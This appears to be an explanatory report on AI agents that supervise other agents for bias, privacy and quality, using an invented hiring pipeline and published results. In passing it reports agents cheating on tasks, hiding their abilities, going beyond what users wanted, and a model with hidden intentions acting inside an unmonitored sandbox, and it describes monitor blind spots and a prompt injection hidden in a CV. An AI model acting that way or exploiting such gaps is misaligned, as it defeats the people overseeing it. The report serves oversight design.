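# AI agents that supervise other AI agents: checks for bias, privacy and quality, and how far the supervisors can be trusted

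## What does it mean for AI agents to supervise other AI agents?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent can open a file, query a database, run code or send an email, and then use the result to choose its next step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly distinguishes agents as systems that take multiple steps without a person programming or directing each one.

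Several agents can form a pipeline, a chain in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input. For Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), the AI company surveyed more than 500 technical leaders and found a shift from automating simple tasks to running multi-step workflows across teams. (Anthropic sells the models that such workflows run on, so it has an interest in that finding.)

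When AI agents supervise other AI agents, a worker agent does a task and additional agents, called supervising agents or supervisors, check its outputs, messages or actions. Most of the difficulties arise because a supervisor is also software, often using the same general kind of language model as the worker.

### One application in a hiring pipeline

A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 job applications a week and handles them with three worker agents. The first reads each CV and covering letter and writes a short summary. The second compares the summary with the job's requirements and gives a score out of 100. The third writes to the candidates, inviting those who score 70 or more to an interview and rejecting the rest. Three supervisors check this work, one for bias, one for privacy and one for quality.

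Agnieszka Nowak, another invented candidate, applies to be an accounts assistant. Her CV lists a *licencjat*, a Polish bachelor's degree, in finance. She mentions in her covering letter that she has dialysis three mornings a week and would prefer an afternoon interview. The reading agent records the *licencjat* as a licence, leaves the degree field empty, and copies the sentence about dialysis into the summary. The scoring agent gives her 58, and the writing agent sends a polite rejection.

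The quality supervisor should detect that a degree has disappeared. It needs the original CV to do this, because a score of 58 is reasonable for the candidate described in the summary, and the email contains no mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues mention a general form of this problem, in which one agent fails to give another the information it needs, or fails to request it.

The privacy supervisor has to check what the agents send each other. The scoring agent doesn't need health details. The writing agent may need to know that Nowak wants an afternoon slot, but not why, so only the half of her sentence containing the request should be passed on. A crude filter that deletes every sentence with a medical word in it would protect her privacy but also delete her request.

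Bias is harder to detect because Nowak's file may look normal even if her score is biased. Her low score might come from the missing degree, her Polish name, or both. The bias supervisor can't tell which from her application alone, so it could rerun the application under the name Emma Clarke and see whether the score changes, or compare scores across many candidates. But changing the name wouldn't reveal a problem with how the reading agent handles foreign degrees. If the agent often misreads them and rarely misreads British ones, Emma Clarke with a *licencjat* will also score 58. Over thousands of applications, that error would systematically disadvantage people who studied abroad.

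The three supervisors therefore need different material at different moments. If a check comes only after the rejection has gone out, Nowak has already lost her interview. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a design proposal, proposes checks between the steps by separate guard agents, each for one type of bias, that correct a biased step before later steps build on it.

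### What a supervisor consists of

The simplest component is a deterministic check, a fixed rule or program that always gives the same result for the same input. It can confirm that the email address on the rejection matches the one on the application, or block any message that contains a national identity number. It can't recognise a *licencjat* as a degree unless someone has added the word to a list.

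To check meaning, developers use a large language model (LLM) judge, which grades or classifies another model's output. In the hiring pipeline, a judge could be given the CV and the summary and told to list every qualification that the summary omits or alters. It can handle wording that nobody anticipated, but its verdict may vary from one run to the next and may be wrong in ways that are hard to predict.

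A supervising agent can combine the two, and it can also act. It might fetch the original CV, hold back the email, or pass the case to a person to decide, which is called escalation.

A supervising agent relies on the trace, the full record of a run: the messages, tool calls, stored data and any visible reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues describe how unwieldy this record is for a human reader. It also includes the agent's plans, the exact inputs it gave each tool and the content it produced, all of it dense and spread over parts of the system that can change or vanish. Even a complete trace can mislead, because the reasoning an agent writes down doesn't always match what drove its actions. The record may also become less useful over time, a possibility that *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examines for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

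### Why people give the checking to AI

The main reason is volume. Suppose each application in the invented pipeline produces 1,250 words of summary, scoring notes and correspondence, which takes five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. For 10,000 applications a week, that is about 833 hours, or 21 people reading for 40 hours each, without time to check any of it against the CVs.

Real figures from Anthropic, a heavy user of agents, are more extreme. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the study's estimates by department. Reading one week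 of agent output would take a person 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

These estimates assume that a reviewer reads every word at 250 words a minute, which no sensible reviewer would do. Much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that nobody needs to see. Anthropic also builds these agents and uses them far more intensively than most employers do. But reading even a tenth of the engineering figure would be a full-time job. Anthropic's employees have responded partly by managing agents instead of reading everything they write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that such work rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions, and Hochstein notes that it includes having one agent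 review another's output.

Investigators can also face more text than people can feasibly read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack involving a swarm of agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which language models handle text). METR gave most of the reading to AI, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and warned in its report that its analysis agents were often unreliable and might have made errors that the team hadn't caught.

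Some people accept the premise but draw other conclusions. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and concludes that the law should forbid large swarms. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to redesign agents around the needs of the human overseer. People can also read a random sample. If a recruiter at the invented employer read 200 complete files a week, the employer would get a fair estimate of how often its pipeline misreads a degree, though Nowak's file would have only a 2% chance of being in the sample. The argument from volume gives good evidence that people can't read everything, but no evidence that an AI supervisor reads well.

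### Guardian agents

The technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) calls AI that oversees other AI a "guardian agent". The trade publication IT Brew credits Gartner with coining the term. Gartner gives guardian agents three roles. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what agents do, so that a person or another AI can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the system is running.

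One supervisor can move between these roles. The privacy supervisor in the hiring example acts as a monitor when it logs the sentence about dialysis for somebody to look at on Monday, and as a protector when it cuts the sentence before the scoring agent receives it. The roles differ mostly in the consequences of a mistake. A false alarm from a monitor wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but one from a protector can remove something the candidate needed the employer to know.

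Gartner predicted in 2025 that guardian agents would make up 10 to 15% of the market for agentic AI by 2030. According to IT Brew, the firm estimates that companies now put under 1% of their agentic AI spending into guardian agents and will put in 5 to 7% by 2028. These forecasts deserve some caution, because Gartner sells advice to buyers of this technology and sellers use its reports as advertising. Bigeye's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026), for instance, is a software vendor's web page promoting a Gartner guide that names the company as a representative vendor. The forecasts also don't show whether the products find faults. IT Brew reports that Gartner's analysts warned that supervisory agents could introduce errors of their own, and recommended real-time monitoring of the guardians and logs that nobody can alter.

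### How to measure a supervisor

Suppose that the quality supervisor reviews 100 applications, again invented, and that the reading agent has made a serious error in ten of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound cases | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The fault rate is the share of all cases that contain a fault, here 10%. Coverage is the share of all cases that the supervisor reviews, here 100%. The detection rate is the share of reviewed faulty cases that it flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually faulty, here 8 out of 17, or about 47%. So more than half of this supervisor's flags are mistaken, even though it catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags only 10% of sound cases.

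The miss rate is the share of all faulty cases that the supervisor never flags, and it depends on coverage as well as on skill:

miss rate = 1 − (coverage × detection rate)

With full coverage, the formula gives 1 − (1 × 0.8), so 20% of faults get through. If the employer saves money by sending only a random half of the applications to the supervisor, it will see about five of the ten faulty cases and catch four of them. The detection rate is still 80%, but six faults in ten now get through, since 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) is 0.6. A vendor can therefore quote a high detection rate for a system that misses most of the faults. The formula assumes a random selection, and an employer that managed to send the riskier half would do better.

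Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute for these measures. The supervisor in the table is right about 89 cases out of 100, while a program that never flagged anything would be right about 90.

Precision also depends on how common the faults are. If only one application in the 100 were faulty, the same supervisor would still raise about ten false alarms, and at best one flag in eleven would be right. Each kind of fault also needs its own table, because Nowak's application counts as faulty for the quality supervisor and the privacy supervisor, for different reasons, and may or may not count as faulty for the bias supervisor.

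Most supervisors can be made stricter or more lenient. A stricter supervisor catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means very little without the false alarm rate. Hall and Thompson found this trade-off when they tested several AI models as auditors of agent transcripts. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cases in which an agent had cheated on its task, and around 80% of those in which an agent had hidden its abilities.

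Hall and Thompson could calculate these rates only because human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour in the transcripts. The table above likewise assumes that somebody knows which ten applications are faulty. An employer with 10,000 applications a week does not have this information. It can see which applications were flagged, but not which faults were missed. This raises the questions of whether the supervisors in any such system can find the faults, and how anyone would know.

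## Where do the supervisors sit, and what can they see and stop?

Whether a supervisor can find a fault depends first on where its developers place it. It can check the plan before an agent acts, the messages that pass between agents, the final output before it leaves the pipeline, or the trace after the work is finished. Earlier checks can generally prevent more, but they have less evidence to work with. Other papers classify the checks differently. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, distinguishes checks before, during and after execution, while *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes seven points of control.

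### Four places for a check

Suppose the invented employer let an agent decide how to handle the applications for the accounts job. The agent might plan to extract each candidate's qualifications, search for the candidates on social media, score them and write to them. A supervisor that read this plan could remove the social media search before the agent opened any profiles. It could also notice steps that are harmless alone but not together. Tallam's example is an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company.

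Checking a plan takes little work per application, because one check may cover thousands of them, and it happens before anything has gone wrong. But a plan only lists intended steps. "Extract each candidate's qualifications" is a good instruction, and nobody reading it could tell that the agent would mistake Agnieszka Nowak's *licencjat*, a Polish bachelor's degree, for a licence.

Supervisors that check the messages between agents can see the work itself while there is still time to change it. The quality supervisor could compare Nowak's summary with her CV before the scoring agent received it, and the privacy supervisor could remove the mention of her dialysis from the same message. Personal data can leak through these internal messages even when the final output contains none. Tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other programs, can go through the same kind of checkpoint.

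The drawback is that the pipeline has to wait at each checkpoint. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), a language model had to approve coding agents' critical requests to the operating system. With about eight such decisions per task, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost 38% more. A rival system, AgentSentinel, made about 64 model calls per task and more than quadrupled both time and cost. An extra minute hardly matters to a job candidate who expects to wait for days, so the employer would probably worry more about the cost.

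The final output is simpler to check, since there is only one per case. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe automated code review as an output check that complements monitoring an agent's actions and reasoning. In the hiring pipeline, an output check can still stop a letter. If the supervisor also has the CV, it can find Nowak's missing degree, but the employer then has to pay for the scoring and writing a second time. For privacy, this check may come too late. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* argues that once a personal detail has passed from one agent to another, it can influence later reasoning in ways that a filter on the final answer can't reliably detect or undo. For example, the scoring agent might lower Nowak's score because of her dialysis without mentioning it.

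A supervisor that reads the traces afterwards has the most evidence. It can compare Nowak's CV, summary, score and letter with those of the other 9,999 candidates that week to find out whether people with foreign degrees do worse than their qualifications would predict. It doesn't delay the run, and the computing it needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the trace. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents against written rules, reports an average of 4.38 seconds per trace. Nearly all of that time is spent on a single model call, in which the model is given a list of the tools, argument names and file types in the run instead of the whole record.

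The weakness is that the rejection letter has already been sent by the time the supervisor checks it. For some work, the operator can avoid this by holding decisions back until they have been checked. If the employer held every rejection until Friday, the bias supervisor could compare a whole week's scores while they could still be corrected. An agent that answers customers on the telephone can't wait, because it has to reply during the call.

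### Plan-triggered guard agents

Running every check at every point would be slow and expensive. *Value-Preserving Architectures* proposes a more selective design for fairness, called plan-triggered guard agents, with three phases: plan, review and execute.

In the planning phase, the agent thinks through its task and proposes a list of actions without carrying them out. In the review phase, an orchestrator (an agent that directs other agents) reads the plan, decides which kinds of bias it could involve, and activates only the guards for those kinds. If a guard can't repair the bias it finds, the plan goes to a human reviewer, who makes the final decision. The agent begins the execution phase only after this review. Because the guards are separate from the main pipeline, an employer could replace one without changing the rest.

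In the proposal's hiring scenario, a human resources system handles several tasks. Purely descriptive tasks, such as reporting on employees, have less need for fairness checks. But when a recruiter asks it to rank two candidates for a software engineering job, the orchestrator activates the gender guard. The system has ranked the man first, although the woman's experience fits the job better. The guard finds that gender may have influenced the ranking, the system flags the case, and the recruiter chooses the woman.

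This is a design proposal that its authors did not test, so the scenario explains what a guard should do but gives no evidence that a real one would do it. The scenario also doesn't quite match the design. The guard finds the bias in a ranking, which exists only after the system has ranked the candidates. A guard that had seen only a plan to "rank the candidates by relevant experience" would have had no bias to find. The guards would therefore need to inspect intermediate results as well, which would add much of the work that checking messages requires.

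The orchestrator is another weak point. If it fails to activate a guard, that guard doesn't check the case at all, however good its detection rate. The orchestrator can also activate only the guards that exist, and an employer with guards for gender, ethnicity and religion might have none that checks for misread foreign degrees.

### Fixed rules and the contract between agents

A supervisor in any of these places can use deterministic checks, an LLM judge or both. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing deterministic rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is that an agent tries to transfer money, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The invented employer could write a similar rule that stops the writing agent from sending a rejection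 when the score is 70 or more. Wang and colleagues found that checking such rules took milliseconds, and a condition this simple can be applied without a model.

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) applies the same idea to the handoffs between agents. Maat is a program that works from a contract, which Elina calls an anchor. The contract lists what the workflow must preserve or obey, such as required fields, approved people and companies, price limits and tax rules. For the hiring pipeline, a contract might require that a candidate's name and email address stay the same from the CV to the letter, that every summary include a degree, that scores lie between 0 and 100, and that only candidates who score 70 or more can be invited.

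Maat checks each message against the contract before the next agent receives it, and uses no language model to do so. Some of its rules cover form, such as whether a required field is present, and others cover content. In a demonstration, a pricing agent did all the arithmetic correctly, but Maat rejected its message because it gave a customer a 40% discount and the contract allowed only 10%. Maat has three modes: off, warn (record the problem and let the work continue), and intervene (halt the work or send it elsewhere).

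Elina tested Maat in 522 trials on six simulated workflows, including invoicing, hospital triage and insurance claims, with between 6 and 15 agents each. Each workflow ran in all three modes with the same errors planted in its data. In the 174 trials in which Maat could intervene, it halted the work 94 times. Elina reviewed every halt by hand and found 59 justified, a precision of about 63%. Of these, 45 stopped the planted error, 13 stopped another real error, and one was an escalation. The other 35 halts were false alarms.

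The first version of Elina's article reported better results in all six workflows, but Elina withdrew the claim because some of the scoring programs had counted false alarms as successes. The corrected results depend heavily on how false alarms are treated. If they are left out, the quality score rose by 8% to 29% with Maat in five workflows and barely changed in the sixth. If they are counted as failed work, which seems fair to whoever was waiting for the work, the workflows with Maat did worse than the unprotected ones in four of the six cases.

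All 35 false alarms came from defects in Maat or its configuration. In 22 cases, Maat had carried over a record of failures from earlier trials and become far too strict. Eight more involved answers that were rightly empty, such as a patient's list of allergies when the patient had none. The hiring contract above has the same flaw, because a rule that every summary must include a degree would catch the error in Nowak's summary but also flag the summary of anyone who never went to university.

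Elina has since repaired these defects, but checked the repairs only by replaying saved outputs. All the trials used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Elina's company keeps the program's inner workings private, so outsiders can't repeat the whole test.

Even a well-configured rule only catches what somebody thought to write down. Elina notes that a fluent but false statement will pass if it breaks no rule. If the reading agent had wrongly written that Nowak's degree was in marketing, the field would still be filled in and correctly formatted. A rule could search the CV for the word "marketing". *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) uses a similar check, which tests whether an agent's answer occurs anywhere in the material it retrieved. But the same rule would reject a correct translation, since "bachelor's degree" doesn't occur in a CV that says *licencjat*. An LLM judge can handle the translation. It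 is also better at judging whether a letter is rude or whether a score makes sense given the summary, though it costs more and is less consistent.

Some requirements could be turned into rules but are hard to write correctly. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues discuss, language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations kept the right meaning. Figures like this may change a lot, because they rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very uncertain. A rule with the wrong meaning is arguably worse than no rule, because it produces the same wrong result every time and looks dependable.

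### Cheap checks first

Developers can combine the two methods by running a lightweight check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on doubtful cases. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) uses this arrangement against prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a document or web page gives an agent instructions that its user never gave.

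Before the agent reads anything, a language model works out which tools the user's request should require. Ordinary code then compares every tool call with that plan, in about six millionths of a second. If a call doesn't fit, it goes to a reasoning model, which takes about 3.6 seconds.

Shavit tested the system on recorded runs of an older agent. The strictest version of the fixed check reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged 40% of harmless tasks. A more lenient version let the agent look up the user's own emails and files unchecked, because reading does no damage until the agent sends or changes something. With that version, the reasoning model cleared about a quarter of the harmless calls that the code had flagged, and none of the harmful ones. This lowered the share of harmless tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%, so the system would still interrupt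 about one harmless task in five. It is unclear how much the system would help today, since the attacks failed against a current agent with no defence.

In this arrangement, the expensive check can remove false alarms but can't find any fault that the cheap check missed:

combined detection rate = detection rate of the cheap check × share of its correct flags that the expensive check confirms

So developers should make the cheap check strict and accept many false alarms. Suppose 1,200 of the week's 10,000 summaries in the hiring pipeline have an empty degree field. A judge could compare just those with the CVs, for about an eighth of the cost of checking all 10,000. It would find Nowak's degree but never look at a summary that listed the wrong degree.

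Afoud and Wu do the reverse, and send the judge only what the fixed checks have passed. This catches more faults, but the judge has to read nearly everything. In their pilot, the fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections at no extra cost. But the fixed checks ran first, so their total includes any faults that the judge would also have caught. The pilot also had only 47 runs, with one small model.

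### Deployments with published results

Anthropic uses a staged supervisor in Claude Code, a program in which its model Claude writes and runs code on a user's computer. The program used to ask the user before each risky action, and users said yes 93% of the time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the supervisor that took over this job. Fixed rules allow actions that can do little harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. All other actions go to a language model that answers yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action, this time reasoning step by step.

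On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second look reduced that to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the formula above, the quick answer caught 93.4% of these actions and the second look confirmed about 89% of those, so together they stopped 83%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the supervisor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

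Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later comparison with people. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, but these facts don't easily explain such a large gap.

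Anthropic limits what the supervisor can see. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, which might mislead it, or the results of the tool calls, which might contain a prompt injection. When Anthropic added this material, the supervisor got worse at catching actions that went too far. The invented employer couldn't fully copy this. Its quality supervisor has to read the CV to notice a missing degree, and a candidate could hide white text in it telling any AI reader to report no problems. The employer could at least keep the CV away from supervisors that don't need it, such as one that only checks whether the summary contains health information.

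OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar supervisor. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do limited damage, and went ahead without review. The supervisor reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

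The same supervisor caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, but its coverage in the snapshot was only 7.2%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden intentions could act inside the sandbox, which the supervisor does not monitor.

Both examples come from companies reporting on their own coding products. Deloitte's *Taking a first step* describes a trial of guardian agents in lending, which is closer to hiring than coding is, but it gives no error rates.

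### What a supervisor can do about a fault

A supervisor that finds a fault can respond in several ways. The table matches five of these responses to faults in the invented hiring pipeline.

| Response | What happens next | A fault that it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The supervisor records the case, and work continues | A score that changes by one point under a different name, which means little until it happens in many files |
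| Warn | Work continues, with a note for the next agent or person | A foreign qualification that the reading agent may have misunderstood |
| Return for correction | The worker agent receives the reason and tries again | Nowak's missing degree |
| Block | The message or action doesn't go through | A letter addressed to the wrong candidate |
| Escalate | A person decides | Scores that regularly fall when a Polish name replaces a British one |

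Tallam adds intermediate responses, such as modifying an action, narrowing an agent's permissions or postponing a step until some condition holds. Modification suits Nowak's sentence about dialysis, because only half of it should reach the writing agent. Tallam also lists rollback, which means undoing a completed action and works for a database entry but not for a rejection the candidate has already read.

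It makes sense to start a new set of rules with the mildest responses. Elina recommends running a new contract in warning mode first, so the operator can see what it would have blocked. In the Maat trials, warning mode would have exposed the false alarms before they stopped any correct work.

Returning work for correction only helps if the worker agent can correct it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, using two small open models. The supervisor stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. After a refusal, they went on to complete 21% of tasks at best, and almost none in the harder shop scenarios. With the extra planning and checking, the models also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Codex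 recovered from more than half of the refusals it received, but it uses far stronger models and does different work.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the retries run out. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, the system accepted the third attempt by default, even if the supervisor still objected. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and if no user is available, it shuts down. Tallam's design lets an action proceed only with explicit approval.

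The last approach would suit rejection letters, because a day's delay would do Nowak much less harm than a mistaken rejection. But a recruiter would have to review the letters that the system held back. If the invented pipeline held 5% of its cases, that would be 500 files a week, or about 42 hours of work at five minutes each.

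## Can a supervising agent detect bias?

A worker agent can show bias in what it writes or in what it decides. A supervisor can see biased writing in a single text, such as a letter telling a woman that warehouse work might be too heavy for her. Biased decisions usually show only across many cases. For example, a supervisor could not tell from a polite rejection letter to Agnieszka Nowak whether people with Polish names or degrees get fewer interviews than they should.

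### Biased wording

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, tested how well language models find bias in text. They combined twelve datasets into 46,781 English texts, including hate speech, stereotypes and sentences that tie an occupation to one gender. About 70% of the texts were biased. They asked each model which groups, if any, a text was biased against. The table gives the results for three of the detectors.

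| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety filter for harmful content | 64.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a large general model | 95.4% | 55.7% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, a small model with special training | 95.3% | 22.5% |

The safety filter's average combines very different results for different kinds of bias. Its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision on a scale from 0 to 100, was 90 on one dataset of hate speech but below 1 on all three datasets about gender and occupation. An employer that runs a general safety filter over its letters will therefore catch most slurs, but it has almost no protection against a letter that assumes a nurse must be a woman.

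The large general model made the opposite error, flagging more than half of the unbiased texts even with ten worked examples in its instructions. DeBERTa, which Majumdar and colleagues trained on texts from the same datasets, found as much bias, raised less than half as many false alarms and took about a sixth of the time.

DeBERTa's false alarms would still be a burden, because biased letters are presumably rare. If 1% of the invented employer's 10,000 weekly letters were biased, DeBERTa would flag about 95 of those 100 and about 2,230 unbiased ones, so only about one flag in 24 would be correct. The share of correct flags would probably be higher in practice, because many of the benchmark's unbiased texts mention the same groups as the biased ones. One of them, for example, objects to people who assume that every black person is a criminal. Ordinary rejection letters are seldom so easy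 to mistake for biased ones. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current general models probably do better too.

Messy text causes a different kind of false alarm. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four LLM judges 3,822 short texts about two named people. Each text answered a loaded question, such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina, and the judge had to decide whether the text pointed to one of them or to neither. They then put typos into roughly three in ten words and asked again. The weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and only 2 from biased to neutral. GPT-5.4 changed 30 to biased and 24 to neutral, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

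They attribute this to the judge having to understand the whole text to call it neutral, but needing only a surviving fragment to pick a person. They didn't check whether the new verdicts matched a stereotype, so the experiment is better evidence of unstable verdicts than of invented prejudice. Agents that write text rarely make typos, so the problem would mostly affect a supervisor that also read recruiters' hurried notes. Using a stronger judge seems to remove most of the problem.

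### Comparing groups

A supervisor can look for biased decisions by comparing outcomes between groups. Suppose 30% of applicants in group A and 24% in group B get an interview. The difference is 6 percentage points, and the ratio is 24 / 30 = 0.8. This is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law that treats ratios below 0.8 as suspect (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*).

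Whether the gap means anything depends on the number of applicants. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / n + 0.24 × 0.76 / n)

where n is the number of applicants in each group. With 100 in each, the standard error is 6.3 points, so a gap of 6 points is well within chance. With 1,000 in each, it falls to 2.0 points. The gap is then about three standard errors, and chance would produce one that large in only about one comparison in 400. The ratio is 0.8 in both cases, which is why a ratio on its own is poor evidence.

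Ten thousand applications a week are spread across many jobs and many groups, so the number from one group for one type of job can be small. If 50 people with Polish names apply for accounts jobs each week, the supervisor needs 20 weeks to collect 1,000 such applications.

A real gap may also have a cause other than bias. Suppose the invented employer interviews 20% of applicants for accounts jobs and 40% of applicants for warehouse jobs, whatever group they belong to. If group A's 1,000 applicants split evenly between the two jobs, 300 of them get interviews. If 800 of group B's 1,000 applicants apply for accounts jobs and 200 for warehouse jobs, only 240 get interviews. The overall rates are 30% and 24%, although the pipeline treats the groups identically within each job. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, note that pooled rates can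 even favour one group while the separate rates favour the other, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The supervisor should therefore compare groups within each job, but this makes every sample smaller.

Equal rates don't prove fairness either. If group B's applicants were better qualified, equal interview rates would mean the pipeline was putting them at a disadvantage. To compare rates, the employer also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and many applicants don't disclose this.

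Comparing groups can expose a problem whose cause nobody suspected. If the supervisor grouped applicants by the country where they studied, it could notice the effect of the misread foreign degrees without knowing that the reading agent had misread them.

### Changing one attribute

In a counterfactual test, the supervisor checks directly whether an attribute affects a decision. It changes one attribute of an application, such as Nowak's name, runs the application again and compares the two decisions. The two versions, called a counterfactual pair, list the same qualifications and are for the same job, so neither the qualifications nor the job can explain a difference between the decisions.

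But language models sometimes give different answers to the same input, so one changed decision isn't evidence of bias. Suppose the supervisor reruns 1,000 applications with British names in place of Polish ones, and 50 decisions change. If 25 candidates get an interview only under the British name and 25 only under the Polish one, the pipeline is unstable but shows no preference. If the split is 40 to 10 in favour of British names, the interview rate is 3 percentage points higher with those names, and the imbalance is more than four times what chance would typically produce. Comparing two groups of 1,000 different candidates couldn't reliably detect a gap of 3 points. Testing each candidate under both names removes the differences between candidates, so the test needs far fewer candidates.

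A single ranking contains no such comparison. The guard agents in *Value-Preserving Architectures* are supposed to notice when gender has influenced a ranking, and they would need to run a test like this to do so.

The test's main weakness is that it checks only the attribute somebody chose to change, so changing the name wouldn't reveal the problem with Nowak's degree.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentFairBench* that the names they used to signal race also suggested social class, so a name test measures the reaction to both.

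The supervisor must also change only the attribute it is testing. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write altered versions of applications. They rejected 42% of the attributes they had planned to test after a quality check showed that the new versions differed in other ways too. A deterministic find-and-replace is safer for names, as long as it also replaces the name in the candidate's email address.

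### What the tests have found

AgentFairBench applies the counterfactual test to job applications, loans and medical triage. Each profile appears with six kinds of name: male and female names for white, black and Hispanic people. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models, three of them from one company.

An earlier draft of their paper reported substantial bias because the spread between the highest and lowest of six scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same application. But six scores will, on average, have a wider spread than two, even if they vary only by chance. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For normally distributed scores, the factor is 2.25, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent bias. A supervisor that tried six names and reported the widest gap could make the same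 mistake repeatedly.

After the correction, a consistent effect remained in 4 of the 14 hiring set-ups and in none of the loan or triage set-ups. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. These gaps are small compared with the models' ordinary variation from run to run.

A small gap in scores can still matter when decisions depend on a cut-off. Suppose the scores in the invented pipeline follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, and 30% of group A reach the 70 needed for an interview. If group B's scores are two points lower throughout, only about 24.5% of group B will reach it.

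The hiring results come from 24 invented profiles, with five names per group. Despite the benchmark's name, each decision came from a single model call rather than a pipeline.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found even less bias by name. Across 11 models and ten fields, swapping names or ethnic details changed 2.2% of decisions, while trivial edits to punctuation or single words changed about 5%. Credentials had more influence in some fields. In hiring, swapping a prestigious credential for an ordinary one, or the reverse, changed 10.9% of decisions. Some employers would call this a legitimate preference, but it could also work against candidates like Nowak, whose university may be unfamiliar.

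Basu and Chakraborty also tried a remedy in which the model only extracted facts into fixed fields, and an ordinary program then applied the same rules to everyone. This reduced the share of changed decisions for seven of nine models, and in hiring the share fell to zero. For GPT-5.2 the overall share rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently. The invented employer could replace its scoring agent with such a program, but the program would still give Nowak no credit for a degree that the reading agent had left out.

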